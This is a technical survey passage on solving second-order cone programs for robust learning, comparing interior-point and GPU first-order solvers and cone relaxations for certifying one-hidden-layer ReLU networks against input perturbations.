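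*CuClarabel* (Chen, Tse and colleagues, 2025) adapts Clarabel to graphics processors and gives Clarabel's rule for the target, which is (1 − α)³ times the current gap, where α is the fraction of the predictor step the solver can take. If α is 90%, the target is 0.1% of the current gap, and if α is 20%, it is 51%. The solver then moves 99% of the largest safe distance along the combined direction.

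ECOS, MOSEK and Clarabel add two non-negative unknowns, τ and κ, to handle problems that have no solution. If τ is positive at the end, dividing the other unknowns by τ gives a solution. If κ is positive, the final point proves that the constraints contradict each other or that the objective has no lower limit. In the earlier example, the largest safe radius for the four emails was 1.41, so if we require a margin of at least 1 for every movement up to 1.5, the solver returns a proof that this is impossible.

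### Fewer steps and less work in each

Multiplying u and t by k > 0 changes the barrier by −2 log k, whatever the cone's dimension. The factor 2 is called the barrier's degree. In Nesterov and Nemirovski's theory, the number of steps needed to shrink the duality gap by a fixed factor is at most proportional to the square root of the total degree. The total degree of m second-order cones is 2m, so this bound grows as √m.

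Writing the same constraint as a semidefinite constraint loses this advantage. If the cone has dimension n_i, the matrix has size n_i, and its determinant is t^(n_i − 2)(t² − ‖u‖²). The standard barrier for semidefinite matrices is minus the logarithm of the determinant, or

−log(t² − ‖u‖²) − (n_i − 2) log t.

The extra term is unnecessary because the first term already keeps t positive, but it raises the degree from 2 to n_i. The bound on the number of steps is then of order √(Σn_i).

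The cone also makes each step cheaper. Let a = t² − ‖u‖². The matrix of second derivatives of the barrier is

(2/a) D + (4/a²) p pᵀ,

where p is the vector (−u, t) and D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each entry of u and −1 for t. The second part has rank one, since all its rows are multiples of p. The inverse is just as simple, namely (a/2) D + r rᵀ with r = (u, t), so the solver never needs to invert a matrix to obtain it. The blocks of W² also consist of a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix. Multiplying a vector of length 1,000 by such a matrix takes a few thousand operations instead of a million.

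Eliminating Δz from the linear equations leaves a system in the n entries of Δx. According to Lobo and colleagues, forming this system takes on the order of n²Σn_i operations, compared with n²Σn_i² if the same problem is written as an SDP. Suppose we train on 1,000 examples with 100 features, and each example has its own ellipsoid. The problem then has 1,000 cones of dimension 101, and its unknowns are 100 weights, an intercept and 1,000 slacks. The table leaves out constant factors and the linear constraints on the slacks.

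| | As an SOCP | As an SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on iterations | √1,000 ≈ 32 | √101,000 ≈ 318 |
| Operations per iteration | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹³ |

The SOCP needs about a tenth as many iterations in the worst case, and each iteration takes about a hundredth of the work. Only the reduction in work per iteration is likely to appear in practice. Lobo and colleagues found that their method took between 5 and 50 iterations over a wide range of problem sizes, and that similar methods for linear and semidefinite programs behaved the same way.

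These operation counts fall further if the solver uses the fact that each slack appears in only one cone. Each cone then involves 102 unknowns instead of 1,101, and forming the system takes about 10⁹ operations. The solver can then eliminate the slacks one at a time, which leaves 101 equations for the weights and the intercept. In this order, doubling the number of examples roughly doubles the work per iteration. The cubic growth that Couellan and Jan quote applies to a solver that treats the whole system as dense.

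Users can also exploit structure that a general solver misses. Andersen, Dahl and colleagues warn in *Interior-point methods for large-scale cone programming* that the reduced system for cone problems is often dense even when the data are sparse. They use CVXOPT, a Python package that lets the user supply a function for solving the linear equations. On an ℓ1-penalised least-squares problem with 100 examples and 2,000 features, their customised solver took 0.24 seconds, while MOSEK version 6 took 66.5 seconds on the direct formulation and 3.43 seconds on a better one. This problem has only linear constraints, but the same approach works with second-order cones.

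### Storing a large cone

Many solvers do not eliminate Δz. They factor the larger matrix that contains P, G and −W², because most of its entries are zero. Factoring can create new non-zero entries, called fill-in, and their number depends on the order in which the solver eliminates the unknowns. For example, if a matrix has non-zero entries only on its diagonal and in its first row and column, eliminating the first unknown first fills the whole matrix, while eliminating it last creates no fill-in.

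ECOS chooses its elimination order once, using a heuristic that keeps fill-in low. If a pivot is too close to zero or has the wrong sign, ECOS replaces it with a number of magnitude about 10⁻⁷, then corrects the resulting error by solving again for the residual. This kept the original solver to about 750 lines of code. Domahidi and colleagues found it faster than most alternatives on small problems and competitive up to about 20,000 variables.

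The blocks of W² are a problem for this approach, because the rank-one part has no zeros. For a cone over 784 pixels, the block has 308,505 distinct entries. ECOS avoids storing them by writing the block as

η²(E + g gᵀ − h hᵀ),

where η is a number, E is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and g and h are vectors. It then adds two unknowns to the linear system, one for g·Δz and one for h·Δz. The products g gᵀ and h hᵀ disappear from the matrix, and only the vectors remain, as two extra rows and columns. The block now takes 2,357 numbers.

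One vector could represent the block, but the diagonal matrix would then have a negative entry. Domahidi and colleagues chose E, g and h so that the factorisation exists for any elimination order.

The saving is much larger for the χ² ball, whose single cone has one entry per training example. With 60,000 images, the dense block would have 1.8 billion distinct entries and take up 14 gigabytes, while the expanded form takes about 180,000 numbers. In *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)*, Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues (2026) reimplement Clarabel's method and expand every second-order cone of dimension above four. They explain that a dense block for a cone of dimension k would make fill-in grow like k² and the work of factoring like k³. SDPT3, an older solver for SOCPs and SDPs, eliminates Δz first and applies a similar idea to the reduced matrix. According to *A Study on the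 Algorithm and Implementation of SDPT3* (2025), it splits that matrix into a sparse part and a few dense vectors, then solves a larger sparse system.

Clarabel also accepts quadratic objectives directly. To handle the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² in a support vector machine, ECOS has to add a cone, whereas Clarabel leaves the penalty in the matrix P. Goulart and Chen report that Clarabel was faster and more robust than competing solvers across their tests, especially on problems with quadratic objectives.

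The same linear algebra gives the derivatives of the solution with respect to the cone program's data. Methods that learn the shape of an ambiguity set need these derivatives. Zhao and colleagues compute them by solving one more linear system of about the same size, however many iterations the solver took. On portfolio problems with 5,000 assets, solving and differentiating on a GPU was 101 to 137 times faster than with CVXPYLayers, a widely used package that does this work on a CPU.

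### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple cores that apply the same instruction to different data. It is well suited to computing the scaling matrix, because each cone's part depends only on that cone's entries of s and z. Factoring a sparse matrix is harder to do in parallel, because general methods choose the order of elimination as they go. Interior-point solvers for convex problems can fix the order in advance, and NVIDIA's cuDSS library now factors such matrices on a GPU.

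CuClarabel uses this library. Chen and colleagues tested it on 120 problems about electricity flow in power grids, each with more than 2,000 cones of dimension 3 or 4. With a limit of one hour per problem, it solved 118, and Clarabel on an ordinary processor solved 104. MOSEK failed on about 40%, even after simplifying the problems first. With each failure counted as a full hour, CuClarabel was on average 4.6 times as fast as Clarabel and 12 times as fast as MOSEK. At lower accuracy, where MOSEK rarely failed, CuClarabel was only about 4 times as fast as MOSEK.

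Comparing solvers at the same nominal tolerance also needs care, because they measure accuracy differently. *A GPU Interior-Point Solver with Macro-Element Condensation for Equilibrium-Based Plasticity* (Essousy and Ferradi, 2026) computes the load at which a concrete beam collapses. MOSEK gave 0.799 with a relative gap tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 1.490 with 10⁻⁷ and 1.514 with its default setting. CuClarabel and the paper's own solver gave 1.517.

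CuClarabel's main strategy assigns one thread to each cone, which assumes that the cones are very small. Chen and colleagues argue that the cones in most large SOCPs have fewer than five entries. The small-cone assumption fails in robust learning when each example has its own ellipsoid over all the features. With 60,000 images, each image would need a cone of dimension 785, and a single thread would have to process every entry of that cone.

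CuClarabel can split the work within each large cone over many threads. Chen and colleagues tested this on portfolio problems with 5 to 30 cones of dimension 5,051, where it was up to 3 times as fast as MOSEK and 40 times as fast as Clarabel. Their benchmarks cover thousands of tiny cones and a few huge ones, but not thousands of large ones. A problem with a single cone shared by all the examples is closer to the portfolio test.

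Zhao and colleagues sort cones into four groups by dimension, with boundaries at 8, 64 and 1,024, and use a different parallel routine for each. On portfolio problems with 5,000 assets and a quadratic objective, their GPU solver took 24 milliseconds for each solve after the first, compared with 98 for Clarabel. They do not claim to be faster than CuClarabel. They also tried starting each solve from the solution of the previous one, which would help when tuning ε over many values. This reduced the number of iterations on quadratic programs but sometimes increased it when there was a large second-order cone.

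If the perturbations are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, the training problem is often an LP, and GPUs can help there too. Montoison and colleagues compared a GPU interior-point solver with the commercial solver Gurobi on 174 LPs, with Gurobi's simplification step turned off. On the 28 largest problems, the GPU solver was about 4 times as fast at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and about twice as fast at 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁸, however, it solved only 158 of the 174 problems, while Gurobi solved 170.

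### Where memory runs out

A direct factorisation has to store all its fill-in, and a GPU usually has much less memory than its host computer. Essousy and Ferradi tested CuClarabel on three engineering problems, using a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. One of the problems computes the stress in a loaded membrane divided into 512,936 tetrahedra, which gives about 10.8 million unknown stresses. CuClarabel ran out of memory on the finest mesh of all three problems. Their own solver completed them by first eliminating each unknown that belongs to only one group of four tetrahedra, which leaves a linear system with about a fifth as many non-zero entries to factor.

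An iterative method that stores no factors needed less memory than the direct method but was slower. As an interior-point method approaches the solution, its linear equations become ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. Iterative methods may then need many more steps. Projection-based solvers avoid these equations or solve better-conditioned ones, but need many more iterations.

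In robust learning, memory can run out even before the factorisation. Storing a full matrix P_i for each of 60,000 images takes 37 billion numbers, or about 295 gigabytes. If each P_i is diagonal, G and the expanded blocks of W² have about 236 million non-zero entries between them. At 12 bytes for each value and its position, they take up about 2.8 gigabytes before fill-in. With one Euclidean ball for all the images, most of the memory is used for the training data, which take up about 0.4 gigabytes.

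## When are first-order or tailored algorithms faster?

First-order methods avoid the repeated factorisations that can exhaust an interior-point solver's memory. They mainly multiply vectors by the data matrix and project points onto the cones, so each step takes little time, but they need many more steps.

### Projecting onto the cone

The projection of a point (u, t) is the nearest pair that lies in the cone. Li, Chen and So (2020), in *Fast Epigraphical Projection-based Incremental Algorithms for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Support Vector Machine*, use a well-known formula with three cases:

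- If ‖u‖ ≤ t, the point is already in the cone and does not move.
- If ‖u‖ ≤ −t, the nearest point is the origin.
- Otherwise, the new t is (‖u‖ + t)/2, and the new u has this length and the same direction as before.

For u = (3, 4) and t = 1, the length of u is 5, so the new t is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Scaling u to length 3 gives (1.8, 2.4). With t = −6 instead, the projection is the origin. The formula follows from the cone's symmetry. If we plot t against ‖u‖, the cone's surface is the diagonal t = ‖u‖, and the point on it nearest to (5, 1) is (3, 3).

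The projection takes one pass over the entries of u. A problem with many cones needs a separate projection for each, and a GPU can compute them in parallel.

### A primal-dual method

Any SOCP can take the form of minimising c·x subject to Ax = b, with x in a product K of cones. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) keeps a current x and a vector y with one multiplier per equation. Each iteration has two steps:

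1. Replace x with the projection onto K of x − τ(c − Aᵀy).
2. Add σ(b − A(2x_new − x_old)) to y.

The first step lowers the objective plus the current penalty for violating the equations. The second step raises the penalty for the equations that the new x violates. The method converges if the step sizes satisfy τσ‖A‖² < 1, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector.

The earlier problem was to find the smallest t for which u = (3, 4) satisfies ‖u‖ ≤ t. Starting from zero with τ = σ = 0.9, the first ten values of t are 0, 1.58, 3.90, 5.73, 6.52, 6.38, 5.73, 5.05, 4.63 and 4.52. They oscillate around 5 and converge to it. The error shrinks by about 23% per iteration on average, so each further correct digit takes about nine iterations. Real problems have matrices that stretch some directions far more than others, and convergence can then take hundreds of thousands of iterations.

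Solvers shorten the spiral by restarting from an average of past iterates, which lies nearer its centre. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Practical GPU-Enhanced Matrix-Free Primal-Dual Method for Large-Scale Conic Programs* that their restarted version has an error of order 1/k after k iterations, compared with 1/√k for the last iterate of plain PDHG. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* that near a solution, the error of a similar method shrinks by a constant factor at each restart. Their main condition is that for every cone, the sum of the primal pair and the dual pair lies strictly inside the cone. In the example, the primal pair is (3, 4) with t = 5 and the dual pair is (−0.6, −0.8) with 1. Their sum is (2.4, 3.2) with 6, which is strictly inside because the vector's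 length is 4, less than 6.

### General solvers on graphics processors

GPUs suit these methods because they multiply sparse matrices by vectors quickly. In *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, Lu and Yang (2025) timed the basic operations on 383 test problems. The GPU's speed advantage in matrix-vector products grew in proportion to problem size. Its advantage in factorising matrices varied with the pattern of non-zeros, and one common type of factorisation showed little clear gain on average.

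SCS, an older first-order solver, solves a linear system in every iteration, either by factoring the matrix once and reusing the factors or by running an iterative method each time. PDCS, the solver by Lin and colleagues, uses PDHG and solves no linear systems. It first rescales the unknowns to improve convergence, and it solved 61 of 62 test problems with rescaling but only 45 without it. Rescaling also stretches the cones, so the closed-form projection no longer applies and PDCS has to solve an equation in one unknown for each cone.

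Lin and colleagues tested the GPU version, cuPDCS, on 1,943 mostly small problems with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and a limit of one hour. cuPDCS solved 1,919 and MOSEK solved 1,935. The geometric mean time, which limits the influence of a few slow runs, was 4.7 seconds for cuPDCS and 0.5 seconds for MOSEK.

The order reversed on very large problems. For a lasso regression with 10,000 examples and 100,000 features, MOSEK was still faster, taking 7 seconds to cuPDCS's 27. With 70,000 examples and 700,000 features, cuPDCS took 28 seconds, the GPU interior-point solver CuClarabel took 211, and MOSEK took 49 minutes. With 750,000 examples and 7.5 million features, cuPDCS took 304 seconds, and all the other solvers had already run out of time or memory on smaller problems. Part of cuPDCS's lead comes from the hardware, because it used a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory while the commercial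 solvers ran on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes. But CuClarabel ran out of memory on the same GPU.

Li, Huang and colleagues built PDHCG-CQP, which handles a quadratic objective directly instead of turning it into a rotated cone. On problems with quadratic objectives and constraints, this cut the time and the number of iterations to about a third. The solver still took 25,811 iterations to reach a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 687,301 to reach 10⁻⁸, whereas interior-point methods typically take 5 to 50.

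The next table shows average times in seconds on 21 such problems, with each failure counted as a full hour.

| Solver | Type | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDHCG-CQP | first-order, GPU | 8.1 | 21.6 | 42.6 |
| PDCS | first-order | 153 | 250 | 664 |
| SCS, one factorisation | first-order | 63 | 215 | 625 |
| MOSEK | interior-point | 16.4 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| COPT | interior-point, GPU | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

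Tightening the tolerance barely changes the running time of the interior-point solvers, because each of their last few steps gains many digits of accuracy. But PDHCG-CQP takes five times as long at 10⁻⁸ as at 10⁻⁴. PDCS solved only 13 of the 21 problems at 10⁻⁴, so its lead on lasso problems does not extend to every kind of problem. On 18 public SOCPs, PDHCG-CQP was slightly faster than the commercial solver Gurobi at 10⁻⁴ (19 seconds against 22) and much slower at 10⁻⁶ (69 against 20).

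### Robust training without a cone solver

A general solver treats every slack ξ_i as an unknown, so training a robust classifier on 60,000 images involves more than 60,000 unknowns. But if all the examples share one ball, w and b determine the slacks, and training minimises an ordinary loss containing a norm over the 785 entries of w and b. Computing a gradient then takes one pass over the data. Software for such problems often exists already. Blanchet and colleagues list the lasso, ridge regression, AdaBoost (which combines many weak classifiers) and dropout (which randomly removes inputs during training) among the methods that distributionally robust optimisation reproduces.

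The norm still causes trouble for gradient methods because of its kinks. Li, Chen and So deal with this for the Wasserstein support vector machine with label flips. They drop the slacks and minimise over w and the transport price λ together:

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ max(1 − m_i, 1 + m_i − κλ, 0) subject to ‖w‖* ≤ λ,

where m_i and κ are again the margin and the price of a label flip. With a Euclidean transport cost, (w, λ) must lie in a second-order cone, so the norm appears only in the projection.

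Their first algorithm takes a step on a small batch of examples and then projects (w, λ) onto the constraint ‖w‖ ≤ λ. Suppose w = (3, 4), λ = 5, ε = 0.1, and the batch contains only the spam email (1, 0.25), with margin −1. With b fixed, a step of size 0.1 moves w to (3.1, 4.025) and λ to 4.99. The length of w is now 5.08, which exceeds λ, so the projection moves the pair to w ≈ (3.07, 3.99) and λ ≈ 5.04.

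The second algorithm takes one example at a time and exactly minimises that example's loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the current point. The loss has three linear pieces, so there are seven cases, depending on which pieces are equal at the solution, and each can be solved by a formula. This algorithm gave more accurate solutions but took longer, so Li, Chen and So also combined the two, starting with batches and finishing with exact steps.

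For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ costs, both algorithms converge at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor with each pass over the data. The curved Euclidean cone can prevent this. Consider minimising 0.1λ + |1 − w₁| subject to ‖(w₁, w₂)‖ ≤ λ, whose solution is w = (1, 0) and λ = 1. The point on the cone's surface with w₁ = 0.995 and λ = 1 is 0.1 away from the solution, but its objective is only 0.005 higher. The objective is therefore a poor measure of the distance left to the solution. Li, Chen and So recover the linear rate if some solution has ‖w‖ strictly below λ, which can happen when label flips rather than feature changes determine λ.

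They compared the algorithms with IPOPT, a general nonlinear solver, on a desktop computer. On the a9a dataset, which has 32,561 examples and 123 features, the exact steps took 13 seconds with a Euclidean cost and IPOPT took 215. With an ℓ1 cost, the combined algorithm took 3 seconds and IPOPT took 156. On a1a, the smallest dataset, the exact steps took 5.5 seconds with a Euclidean cost and IPOPT took 8.6. IPOPT does not exploit the problem's cone structure, so a cone solver would probably have narrowed the gap.

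### Linear adversarial training

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) described the optimisation as "still quite inefficient" and recommended tailored solvers. Ribeiro and colleagues later developed these for logistic classification and regression.

For classification, one first-order method adds a variable t that bounds the dual norm of w, then minimises the average of log(1 + exp(εt − m_i)) subject to ‖w‖* ≤ t. This makes the objective smooth, so the method takes gradient steps and projects after each one. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the projection sorts the absolute weights and shrinks them all by the same amount, setting any smaller than that amount to zero.

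Ribeiro and colleagues compared this with the fast gradient sign method, which is common in deep learning and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model, this single step already gives the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, so a longer attack gains nothing. But the resulting loss has kinks because it contains ‖w‖₁, so the error of gradient descent after k iterations falls like 1/√k. With the extra variable, the error falls like 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000, 100 and 10 iterations respectively. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend momentum for small training sets and SAGA for large ones. SAGA computes the gradient of one example per step and stores the latest gradient of every other example.

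Regression has a different structure, because the loss is (|r_i| + ε‖w‖*)², where r_i is the residual of example i. Ribeiro and colleagues use the fact that for positive numbers a and c,

(a + c)² = the smallest value of a²/η + c²/(1 − η) over η between 0 and 1,

reached at η = a/(a + c). For a = 1 and c = 2, the best η is 1/3, and both sides equal 9. With a Euclidean ball, a = |r_i| and c = ε‖w‖. If we fix every η_i, the problem is a ridge regression with a weight on each example, which has a closed-form solution. The algorithm alternates between solving for w and updating the η_i.

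For the earlier data, with feature 1, targets 1 and 3, and ε = 0.5, the least-squares solution is w = 2. Starting there, the updates give 1.6, 1.40, 1.31 and 1.26, approaching the optimum of 1.2. The software adds a tiny constant (10⁻²⁰ in the experiments) to avoid dividing by zero when a residual or weight is near zero.

Each iteration solves a linear system with d or N unknowns, whichever is smaller. The wheat data have 504 examples and 55,067 features, so using the smaller system cuts the work by a factor of roughly 12,000, ignoring constants. The algorithm finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY, a general modelling package, had not converged after a day with its default solver. The gap in running time between the algorithm and a good interior-point solver was much smaller. The next table gives running times in seconds.

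| Parameters | Repeated ridge regression | MOSEK | CVXPY default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 12.9 | 31.6 | 141.0 |
| 30,000 | 41.9 | 100.3 | 164.6 |

The method also works inside larger algorithms. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses it to solve the adversarial regressions that arise when finding a few directions that summarise the data, each using few features.

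### Small batches for the χ² ball

The χ² ball needs a cone with one entry per training example, which makes small batches attractive. But the worst-case mean loss over a batch is lower on average than over the whole dataset, because a batch may contain no examples with a large loss. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 with ρ = 1, the worst-case mean is 3.32. If we draw two of the four and keep the same limit on the divergence, the worst-case mean averages only 2.94 over all pairs. Using more batches does not remove this bias, but using larger ones reduces it.

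*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* bounds the bias and proves that the number of gradients needed does not depend on the number of training examples or parameters. It also analyses an estimator that corrects the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch. In experiments on the MNIST and ImageNet image datasets, the methods were 9 to 36 times more efficient than computing the gradient on all the data. The trimmed method that Zhai and colleagues proposed a year later also applies the χ² formula to each batch, so it has the same kind of bias.

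### Choosing a method

If the uncertainty sets all have the same shape, a tailored algorithm can replace the cone program. Otherwise, the choice between first-order and interior-point methods depends on whether a factorisation fits in memory and how accurate the answer must be. Machine learning rarely needs eight digits of accuracy, because the error from a finite training set is usually far larger than 10⁻⁴.

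None of these papers timed a classifier with a separate ellipsoid for each of tens of thousands of examples. The closest test is a set of portfolio problems by Lin and colleagues, in which the number of cones grows with the number of trading periods.

| Problem | Method | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|
| Any cones, fewer than 50,000 non-zero coefficients | interior-point | MOSEK 0.05 s, cuPDCS 2.4 s (Lin and colleagues) |
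| Any cones, tolerance of 10⁻⁸, factors fit in memory | interior-point | MOSEK 16.8 s, PDHCG-CQP 42.6 s (Li, Huang and colleagues) |
| Many cones, tolerance of 10⁻⁶, factors near the memory limit | first-order on a GPU | 1,440 periods: cuPDCS 532 s, CuClarabel 639 s; 3,600 periods: only cuPDCS finished, in 1,332 s (Lin and colleagues) |
| One shared norm, hinge loss, N = 32,561, d = 123 | steps on single examples with projection | 13 s, IPOPT 215 s (Li, Chen and So) |
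| One shared norm, squared loss, N = 504, d = 55,067 | repeated ridge regression | under 5 minutes, CVXPY default over a day (Ribeiro and colleagues) |
| χ² ball, large N | gradients on small batches | 9 to 36 times more efficient than full gradients (*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*) |

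## Can second-order cones certify or train a neural network?

For a linear classifier, the dual norm gives the perturbation that lowers the score most. A neural network applies a nonlinear function between its weighted sums, so finding the worst perturbation is a non-convex problem. Cones can still help certify a trained network, which means proving that no allowed perturbation of a given image changes the predicted class. For networks with one hidden layer, they can also make the training problem convex.

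### The worst margin of a network

In a network with one hidden layer, hidden unit j computes a weighted sum of the inputs, s_j = w_j·x, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to get z_j = max(0, s_j). The network scores each class by a weighted sum of the z_j and predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose the network classifies an image x̄ correctly. For any other class, the wrong score minus the right score is c·z, where c is the difference between the two classes' weights. The adversary wants to

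maximise c·z subject to z_j = max(0, w_j·x) for every j and ‖x − x̄‖∞ ≤ ε.

If the maximum is negative, no allowed perturbation makes the network prefer that class. With ten classes, certifying one image means solving nine such problems.

The objective is linear, but the points (s, max(0, s)) form a bent line, which is not convex. Exact methods work through cases based on which hidden units are active, and 500 units can produce up to 2^500 cases. A relaxation replaces the bent line with a larger convex set, so the relaxed maximum is at least the true one. If the relaxed maximum is negative, the image is robust. If it is positive, either the image is vulnerable or the relaxation is too loose.

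Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly moves the image in a direction that raises the loss and then returns it to the allowed set. The share of images that survive it is an upper bound on the share that are robust.

### The linear and semidefinite relaxations

Suppose s_j must lie between ℓ_j and u_j. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is either always active or always inactive, and z_j is linear in x. Otherwise, the smallest convex set that contains the bent line is the triangle

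z_j ≥ 0, z_j ≥ s_j, z_j ≤ u_j(s_j − ℓ_j)/(u_j − ℓ_j).

With an ℓ∞ bound on the perturbation, the relaxed problem is an LP. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used this relaxation in 2018 to train and certify networks.

For example, let two inputs range between −1 and 1, and let the hidden units be z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The wrong class scores z₁ + z₂ and the right class always scores 2.9. The network is robust because z₁ + z₂ is at most 2. Both weighted sums s_j lie between −2 and 2, so the triangles give the upper bound z_j ≤ (s_j + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which can reach 3, so the LP fails to certify the network. Its solution has x = (1, 0) and z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, but both hidden units actually output 1 on this input.

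Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed a tighter relaxation in 2018. It uses the fact that z = max(0, s) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0.

The last equation contains products of unknowns. We can collect these products in a matrix P, with one row and one column for the number 1, for each input and for each hidden unit. The conditions are then linear in the entries of P. A matrix of true products is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Dropping the rank condition leaves an SDP. For 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, P has 1,285 rows and 826,255 distinct entries.

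In the example, the SDP bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which certifies the network but is still above the true maximum of 2. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) explains where such gaps come from. A positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which resembles a separate run of the network, and the SDP imposes the ReLU equation only on their total. In the example, the first run has x = (1, 0) and z = (1.21, 1.21), and the second has x = (0, 1) and z = (0.5, −0.5). The product z₁(z₁ − s₁) should be zero in each run, but it is 0.25 in the first and −0.25 in the second, so the total is zero and satisfies the SDP's constraint.

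Brown and colleagues prove that a related formulation is exact if the rank-one matrices come from vectors with no negative entries. This condition makes the problem intractable, so the SDP keeps only the part of the condition that solvers can handle.

### Cones for a few selected products

An SDP has a variable for every product, while an LP has none. In October 2026, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, proposed a compromise that keeps a few products and ties them together with small cones. It has five steps:

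1. Start with the LP and its triangles.
2. Choose some pairs of an input and a hidden unit. For each pair, add a variable η_ij that stands for x_i z_j. Also add ξ_i for x_i² and ζ_j for z_j².
3. Limit each η_ij using the known ranges of its factors. If x_i is at least a and z_j is at least 0, then (x_i − a)z_j ≥ 0, so η_ij ≥ a z_j. Combining the upper and lower limits of both factors gives four such inequalities, known as McCormick bounds.
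4. Add the rotated cones x_i² ≤ ξ_i, z_j² ≤ ζ_j and η_ij² ≤ ξ_i ζ_j. The last of these requires a 2×2 block of P to be positive semidefinite.
5. Use the ReLU equation. Since z_j² = z_j s_j, the variable ζ_j must equal the weighted sum of the products x_i z_j over all inputs i. A variable r_j, limited to a range that is sure to contain their sum, stands in for the products that were left out.

Suppose we keep all four input–unit products in the example and test the LP's solution, x = (1, 0) with z₁ = 1.5. Because x₁ is at its upper limit, the McCormick bounds force η₁₁ = z₁ = 1.5. Because x₂ = 0, they allow η₂₁ to be at most 2 − z₁ = 0.5. Step 5 then gives ζ₁ ≤ 2, which violates the cone constraint z₁² ≤ ζ₁ because z₁² = 2.25. With the cone constraints, the optimum has z₁ = z₂ = √2, so the bound falls to 2.83, which is enough to certify the network.

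| Relaxation | Bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|
| LP | 3 |
| Second-order cones | 2.83 |
| SDP | 2.41 |
| True maximum | 2 |

Maleki and colleagues prove that the bounds always come in this order if the three relaxations share the same ranges and linear constraints.

The bound depends heavily on which products we keep. If we keep only the products with x₁, or only those with x₂, the range of r_j is so wide that the bound in the example goes back to 3. An MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units has 392,000 products of an input and a hidden unit, and the baseline setting keeps 16 of them. The method chooses them separately for each image and wrong class, scoring each product by multiplying the connecting weight, the hidden unit's influence on the margin, the width of the input's range and the hidden unit's upper limit.

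The baseline setting also includes up to eight products of two hidden units and eight of two inputs. Maleki and colleagues note that extra products need not improve the bound, and these cannot. No equation like the one in step 5 contains them, so the solver can always set the variable for z₁z₂ to the product of z₁ and z₂. This value satisfies both the McCormick bounds and the cone, because ζ₁ and ζ₂ can be at least z₁² and z₂². The same argument works for two inputs, so only the products that link one layer to the next can tighten the relaxation.

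### What 2×2 blocks miss

The matrix with rows (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) satisfies all three rotated-cone constraints, since each 2×2 principal block has determinant 1 × 1 − (−1)² = 0. But it violates the SDP constraint, because it maps (1, 1, 1) to (−1, −1, −1) and so has an eigenvalue of −1. Its entries also can't be the pairwise products of three numbers. Each number would need to have size 1 and the opposite sign to the other two, but two of any three non-zero numbers share a sign.

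The same thing happens in the example network. At the cone program's solution, the block of P for the number 1, the input x₂ and the unit z₁ has the rows (1, 0, 1.41), (0, 1, 0.59) and (1.41, 0.59, 2). Its 2×2 principal blocks are all positive semidefinite, but its determinant is −0.34, so the full block is not. If we read the entries as averages, z₁ has mean 1.41 and mean square 2, so its variance is zero. Its covariance with x₂ should then also be zero, but the entries give 0.59.

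Adding more 2×2 blocks would not help here, because the program already contains every useful one. By Fawzi's theorem, no finite number of second-order cones can impose full positive semidefiniteness on 3×3 matrices.

### The test on MNIST

Maleki and colleagues tested the relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, trained for robustness with an SDP-based method. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The LP certified 12.31% of the images, the cone relaxation 52.31% and the SDP 86.15%. The PGD attack showed that at most 90% could be certified. Each image took about 19 seconds with the cone program and 329 minutes with the SDP. MOSEK solved both on the same six-core processor.

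The paper does not state the number of images. The three certified shares equal 8, 34 and 56 images out of 65, so the number is probably 65 or a multiple of it. If the attack used the same set, the 90% figure would need 130 images. With 65 images, the standard error of the 52% figure is about six percentage points. The test was so small because the SDP takes 329 minutes per image, or about 15 days for 65 images.

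The gap between 12% and 52% may overstate what the cones contribute. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports results for a network of the same design, trained by the same method and tested at the same ε. The average SDP time is identical to the second decimal place and the SDP result is similar, at 88%, but the LP certified 42%, not 12%. A different sample of images is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Against the earlier LP figure, the gain from the cones would be about 10 points.

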